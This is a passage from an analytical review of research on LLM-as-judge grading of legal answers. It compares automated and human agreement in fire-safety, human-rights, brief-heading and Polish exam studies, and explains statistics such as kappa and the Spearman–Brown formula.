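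The fire-safety study, which gives more usable figures, took its questions from a South Korean government petition portal and used the National Fire Agency's official replies as reference answers. South Korean fire rules run from an act down through a decree and an enforcement rule to technical standards, and a rule at one level often depends on a definition in another text. For example, one petitioner asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards a floor's area. The fire-safety decree doesn't define floor area and refers to the decree under the Building Act.

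GPT-4o gave each answer a 1 if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply, and a 0 otherwise. Two of the authors graded GPT-4o's own answers in the same way:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Chance alone would produce about 55% agreement here, so 88.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74. That is good, though the two authors agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.88. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it was nearly always stricter than they were, even though it was grading its own answers.

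Many of the judge's harsh mistakes involved short official replies. If the model's answer included correct details that the official reply didn't mention, the judge tended to mark it down. The judge was given only the question and the two answers, not the regulations, so it couldn't check the extra details. In the rare lenient mistakes, the judge accepted a generic answer that failed to name the body concerned, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

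Chae and colleagues argue that the graders didn't need legal expertise because they had the official reply and the relevant provisions in front of them. That's reasonable for deciding whether two answers match, but less so for noticing that an official reply is out of date or that a different answer is equally defensible. A lawyer might have disagreed with both the authors and the automated judge.

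### Completeness: the human rights study

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. When someone complains that a state has violated it, the Court usually asks in turn whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The last step is about proportionality, and is often where the case is decided.

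GPT-5.4 read the facts and the relevant national law, about 5,000 words on average, then wrote an assessment and predicted the result. The researchers tried three prompts. The first gave no advice on method, the second included a legal expert's description of the four steps, and the third used steps the model had derived from the Court's guide to Article 10.

Three senior law students trained in the Court's case law graded 30 pairs of assessments from 22 cases under an expert's supervision. They saw the Court's own reasoning alongside the assessments. They recorded whether each step was present and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. They also rated each whole assessment from 1 to 5 for conciseness, meaning the absence of irrelevant information. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 followed the same instructions.

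The table compares each judge with the students' combined ratings. The last two columns are Spearman correlations with the students' average.

| Judge | Is the step there? | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% agreement | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% agreement | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% agreement | 0.33 | 0.23 |

On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other much more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. The researchers conclude that the judges' grades match "a shared model pattern" rather than human judgment, which makes them reliable but not valid. If so, taking a vote among two or three judges would make the grades look more certain without making them more accurate. On conciseness, agreement was low in both groups, with an alpha of 0.08 for the judges and 0.11 for the students.

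The judges and the students also disagreed about which step was weakest. For two of the three prompts, the judges gave their lowest scores to the step on legitimate aims, while the students found necessity weakest under every prompt. A developer who relied on the judges might therefore have worked on the wrong step. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, for example, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners, the Court accepted that prison staff couldn't reasonably check large volumes of such material, and found the restriction proportionate. Two of GPT-5.4's assessments missed this point and scored only 2 for necessity.

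Comprehensiveness grades also had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the prediction was right. The prompt with the best-rated reasoning predicted 77% of cases correctly, the same as always answering "violation".

### How 96% agreement can mean almost nothing

Two reviewers check whether each of 100 steps is present. Each marks 98 as present and two as missing, but they mark different steps as missing. They agree on 96 steps, so their raw agreement is 96%.

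If they had assigned the same grades at random, they would both say "present" 0.98 × 0.98 of the time and both say "missing" 0.02 × 0.02 of the time, which adds up to 0.9608. Kappa is therefore

(0.96 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) = −0.02

The exercise was meant to find missing steps, and their agreement was very slightly worse than chance because they never both marked the same step as missing. If half the steps had been missing, 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92.

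The human rights study comes close to the first situation. The three students disagreed about whether a step was present in only 11 of 240 cases, yet their kappa was 0.14. The published averages imply that only 13 of their 720 individual ratings were "missing", that exactly two students marked the same step as missing in just two cases, and that all three never did.

A program that always answered "present" would therefore have matched the majority on 238 of the 240 steps, or 99%, which is better than any of the three judges. The judges' 96% to 98% agreement shows that GPT-5.4 nearly always included the steps and that the judges could recognize them, but not that they would detect a missing step. There is reason to doubt they would, because judges in Fox and colleagues' tests on medical notes caught altered facts far more often than deleted ones.

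### Does the same bunching excuse the judges?

The researchers reasonably question whether the students' low alpha of 0.09 reflects real disagreement. They point out that most scores were 4s and 5s, that the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and that chance-corrected statistics are not very informative when scores vary so little.

But bunching could also explain the judges' low correlations with people. If nearly all the assessments are about equally good, small differences between them are mostly noise, which even an excellent judge can't predict. The paper uses bunching to excuse low agreement among people, but counts low correlations with the same people as evidence against the judges.

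A standard formula from test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three students and r = 0.09, the reliability of the students' average is 0.27 ÷ 1.18, or 0.23. A perfect judge's expected correlation with that average is at most the square root of 0.23, about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two thirds of that maximum, and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is about one third.

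The true ceiling is probably higher than 0.48, because alpha also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Those differences don't affect a correlation, so alpha understates how consistently the students ranked the assessments. The calculation means that a correlation of 0.33 is much less bad than it looks, though this doesn't favor Claude Opus 4.7 in particular.

The judges may also have agreed more closely with each other partly because their scores were more spread out. For the prompt without advice, the judges marked 8% of steps as missing, while the students marked 4%, and the judges' comprehensiveness scores varied more. A missing step scores 0, far from the usual 4 or 5, so if the judges gave 0 to the same steps, that alone would raise their alpha considerably. The students never all agreed that a step was missing, so any zeros included in their alpha would have counted as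 large disagreements.

The correlations therefore show that this sample can't validate the judges, not that the judges are invalid. That is almost as serious a problem for anyone planning to replace human graders with them. The mismatch over which step was weakest is better evidence against the judges, because it comes from comparing averages over many ratings, where random disagreement matters less.

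A better test would include some clearly bad assessments, made by deleting the necessity step or by using a much weaker model. If the students then agreed with each other and the judges still disagreed with them, that would be strong evidence against the judges.

### Conciseness and relevance

Automated graders' agreement with human reviewers is consistently poor on whether a text contains irrelevant material. The three judges' correlations of 0.23 to 0.28 are low, as are LeMAJ's correlations of 0.35 to 0.37 on relevance. In Heddaya and colleagues' study of Supreme Court summaries, an LLM judge's rankings were almost unrelated to law students' views on which summaries left out irrelevant information.

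Human reviewers also agree little about conciseness and pertinence. The students' alpha for conciseness was 0.11, and the German reviewers' kappa for pertinence was also 0.11. These are different statistics from different tasks, but both sets of labels are too inconsistent to be a good test of an automated grader.

GPT-5.5 closely matched the students' average conciseness score but agreed little with them about which assessments were padded. Its scores averaged only 0.01 points above theirs, but the correlation was 0.23, the lowest of the three models. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.44 points above the students and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.54 below, so the same assessment's score could differ by about a point depending on which of these two models graded it.

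The study includes a more objective measure that could help. Both the Court and GPT-5.4 cite numbered paragraphs of the facts, so a program can compare the two lists, and two graders would get the same count. GPT-5.4 cited about 21 paragraphs per case and the Court about 13. Every paragraph GPT-5.4 cited existed, and it cited more than 80% of the paragraphs it could see that the Court had relied on. On this measure the assessments were well grounded and fairly complete, but they included many facts that the Court hadn't needed, some of which could still have been useful to a reader.

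### Overall grades: headings and exam papers

In US Supreme Court briefs, a section heading usually states the section's argument. Woo and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, grade headings from 1 to 5 using published advice on legal writing. The lawyers' headings averaged 3.4. After the researchers removed those that o3-mini rated 3 or lower, the remaining headings averaged 4.0, still below the 4.3 average for GPT-4o's headings.

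The researchers had difficulty checking the automated judge against people. They recruited people with law-related degrees and jobs through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, paid them an average of $13.70 an hour, and gave them an entrance test. In a first round of 42 headings, the average human and automated scores were close, at 3.37 and 3.48. Both sets of scores were higher for the model-written headings than for the lawyers', with a bigger gap in the human scores.

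But the raters often disagreed, and some gave such generic explanations that the researchers suspected them of using AI. One complained that the text was too short to "attract much readers". If raters paste in a chatbot's opinion, comparing the automated judge with human raters partly measures how well two language models agree. Researchers in other studies that use crowd workers could have the same problem without noticing it.

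For a second round, the researchers rewrote the instructions and disabled copying and pasting. An attorney among the authors scored each rating from 1 to 5 for fairness, without being told which were automated. For ratings of ten summary headings, the automated judge's fairness scores averaged 4.6, while the three human raters' averaged 2.4, 3.9 and 4.2. On the related task of supplying a missing heading, the automated judge averaged 4.9 and the best human rater 4.3.

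This result is favourable, but it doesn't measure agreement in the usual sense. The attorney saw each rating with its justification, and language models are good at writing plausible justifications. A rating of 4 can seem fair to someone who would have given a 2 if asked first. The result would have been more convincing if the attorney had graded the headings without seeing any ratings. The check also covered only ten headings per task and relied on one attorney, who had worked on the project.

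In the attorney's review of errors, headings the judge rated 4 or 5 were clearly better than those rated 3 or below, but the difference between a 4 and a 5 was sometimes arbitrary. The judge gave a 5 and a 4 to two headings that differed only in a capital letter and a full stop. The distinction between a 3 and a 4 wasn't entirely reliable either. A heading that said the petitioners had a significant legal interest in the subject matter of "this litigation" got a 3, while one that said "this case" got a 4.

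The Polish study had the most authoritative human graders, the official committee for the National Appeal Chamber's entrance exam. The chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and its candidates take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a ruling on a set of facts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, took the 2025 exam under the same conditions as the human candidates, and the committee marked their work.

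The models did well enough on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part. Karp and colleagues had prepared using five past exams, with results that looked satisfactory. An LLM judge that graded the rulings against a reference answer often disagreed with the committee. The committee found wrong citations and weak arguments, which a grader that mainly checks for resemblance to the reference can miss when a ruling is fluent.

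The study covered only three models and one exam, which is too little to estimate how often such a judge would be wrong. It is still a useful warning to developers, because only the committee's marks counted and the team's own measures had not predicted the result.

### What seems to help

In these studies, automated judges agreed most closely with human reviewers when they had something specific to compare. The fire-safety judge had an official answer to check against and a yes-or-no question to decide. Tan and colleagues' program, which matched a summary against a list of points, reached 0.94. GAVEL's check against annotators also tested narrow tasks, such as extracting a filing date. A judge has much less to compare against when it rates how "comprehensive" a proportionality analysis is.

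Marking the important passages may help further. GreekBarBench, a 2025 benchmark based on the Greek bar exam, scores answers for their facts, cited articles and analysis. According to *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the benchmark's automated judges matched experts only when their rubrics pointed to passages that experts had marked in the reference answers. This makes sense for legal text, because a judge told only that an answer should resemble a 300-word reference may give credit for repeating the background. Marking the sentence that contains an exception identifies what the answer has to include.

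These results don't prove that reference answers cause better agreement. The studies that used them also tended to ask easier questions, and a program that copies the human procedure will get similar scores. The human rights judges had the Court's own reasoning to compare with and still had low correlations. To settle the question, someone would have to grade the same summaries with and without marked passages.

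Lawyers also have to spend time preparing these aids. The fire-safety study could use replies that officials had already written, but a firm with a new contract has no such replies. Marked references are much more practical for a fixed set of test questions that the firm uses repeatedly to compare tools.

### What a given level of agreement permits

A judge can be good enough for one job and useless for another. The table gives a cautious reading of what each study supports.

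| Study | Ranking systems | Sorting answers for review | Replacing a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Yes, for similar questions | Promising, if there is an official answer | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, if the gap is large | Not tested | No |
| *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* | Some support | No | No |
| Woo and colleagues | Some support | Perhaps, to find clearly weak headings | No |
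| Karp and colleagues | No | No | No |

Using a judge to rank systems requires the least agreement with human reviewers, because random errors on single answers tend to cancel out. Suppose one system is really 0.3 points better than another, and the judge's error on each answer has a standard deviation of 1. With 20 answers from each system, the measured gap will typically be off by √(2 ÷ 20), or 0.32, and the worse system will rank first about one time in six. With 1,000 answers from each, the typical error falls to 0.04.

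This is why weak correlations in the human rights study are compatible with a useful ranking. All three judges and all three students ranked the expert's prompt first, the guide-based prompt second and the prompt without advice last. But with only three prompts, two graders ranking at random would produce the same order one time in six.

Grading more answers does not reduce a judge's bias. Karp and colleagues' review of earlier work lists several known biases, including a preference for long answers. If one system writes longer answers than another, that preference will favour it in every comparison. Using different judges for different systems also introduces a bias that grading more answers won't remove. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 gave conciseness scores about a point apart, so comparing a system graded by one with a system graded by the other would be meaningless.

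Small differences in score can also come from variation between runs of the same model. Yang and colleagues ran one model three times and got average scores of 2.15, 2.09 and 2.20. Two other models in their main results were only 0.03 apart, which is too small a gap to show which is better.

Still, a judge can be a big improvement on measuring word overlap. In the fire-safety study, when the models were given all the relevant provisions, Qwen3-8B scored 39 on ROUGE-L and GPT-4o scored 26. The judge accepted 18% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 59% of GPT-4o's, so a developer who chose by ROUGE-L would probably have picked the worse system.

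Sorting answers for review is harder, because errors on single answers no longer cancel out. The judge's usefulness depends on how many bad answers it passes and how many good ones it sends to a reviewer. At the rates in the fire-safety figures, the judge would pass 621 of 1,000 answers, nine of them wrong, and send 379 to a reviewer, who would find that 108 were fine. That would save more than half the review work. But if the researchers checked only about 100 answers, the 0.9% that the judge wrongly passed would be a single answer, and the true rate could be several times higher.

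The share of passed answers that are wrong also depends on the system that wrote them. The judge passed about 3% of the wrong answers and 85% of the right ones. In the study, 28% of the answers were wrong, so about 1.4% of those that passed were wrong. If the judge had the same pass rates on a weaker system that got 60% wrong, more than 5% of the answers it passed would be wrong. A firm that switches to a different model for writing summaries therefore needs to measure this share again.

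To replace a reviewer, an automated judge should agree with lawyers about as well as lawyers agree with each other, including on the rare errors that matter most. Even the fire-safety judge fell short, with a kappa of 0.74 against 0.88 for the two people. Woo and colleagues come closest to claiming that a judge meets this standard. They found theirs more reliable than the people they hired, but those people may not have done the work themselves. Karp and colleagues add that the goal in law is to be "always correct" rather than "correct on average". Human reviewers don't achieve that either, but a client can hold a lawyer responsible for a mistake.

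When a firm tests an automated grader on summaries with known errors, the number of errors matters more than the number of summaries. A grader that catches all 20 errors in a test could still miss up to about 14% of errors in ordinary use, at the 95% confidence level. If the test contains 300 errors and the grader catches them all, that limit falls to about 1%.
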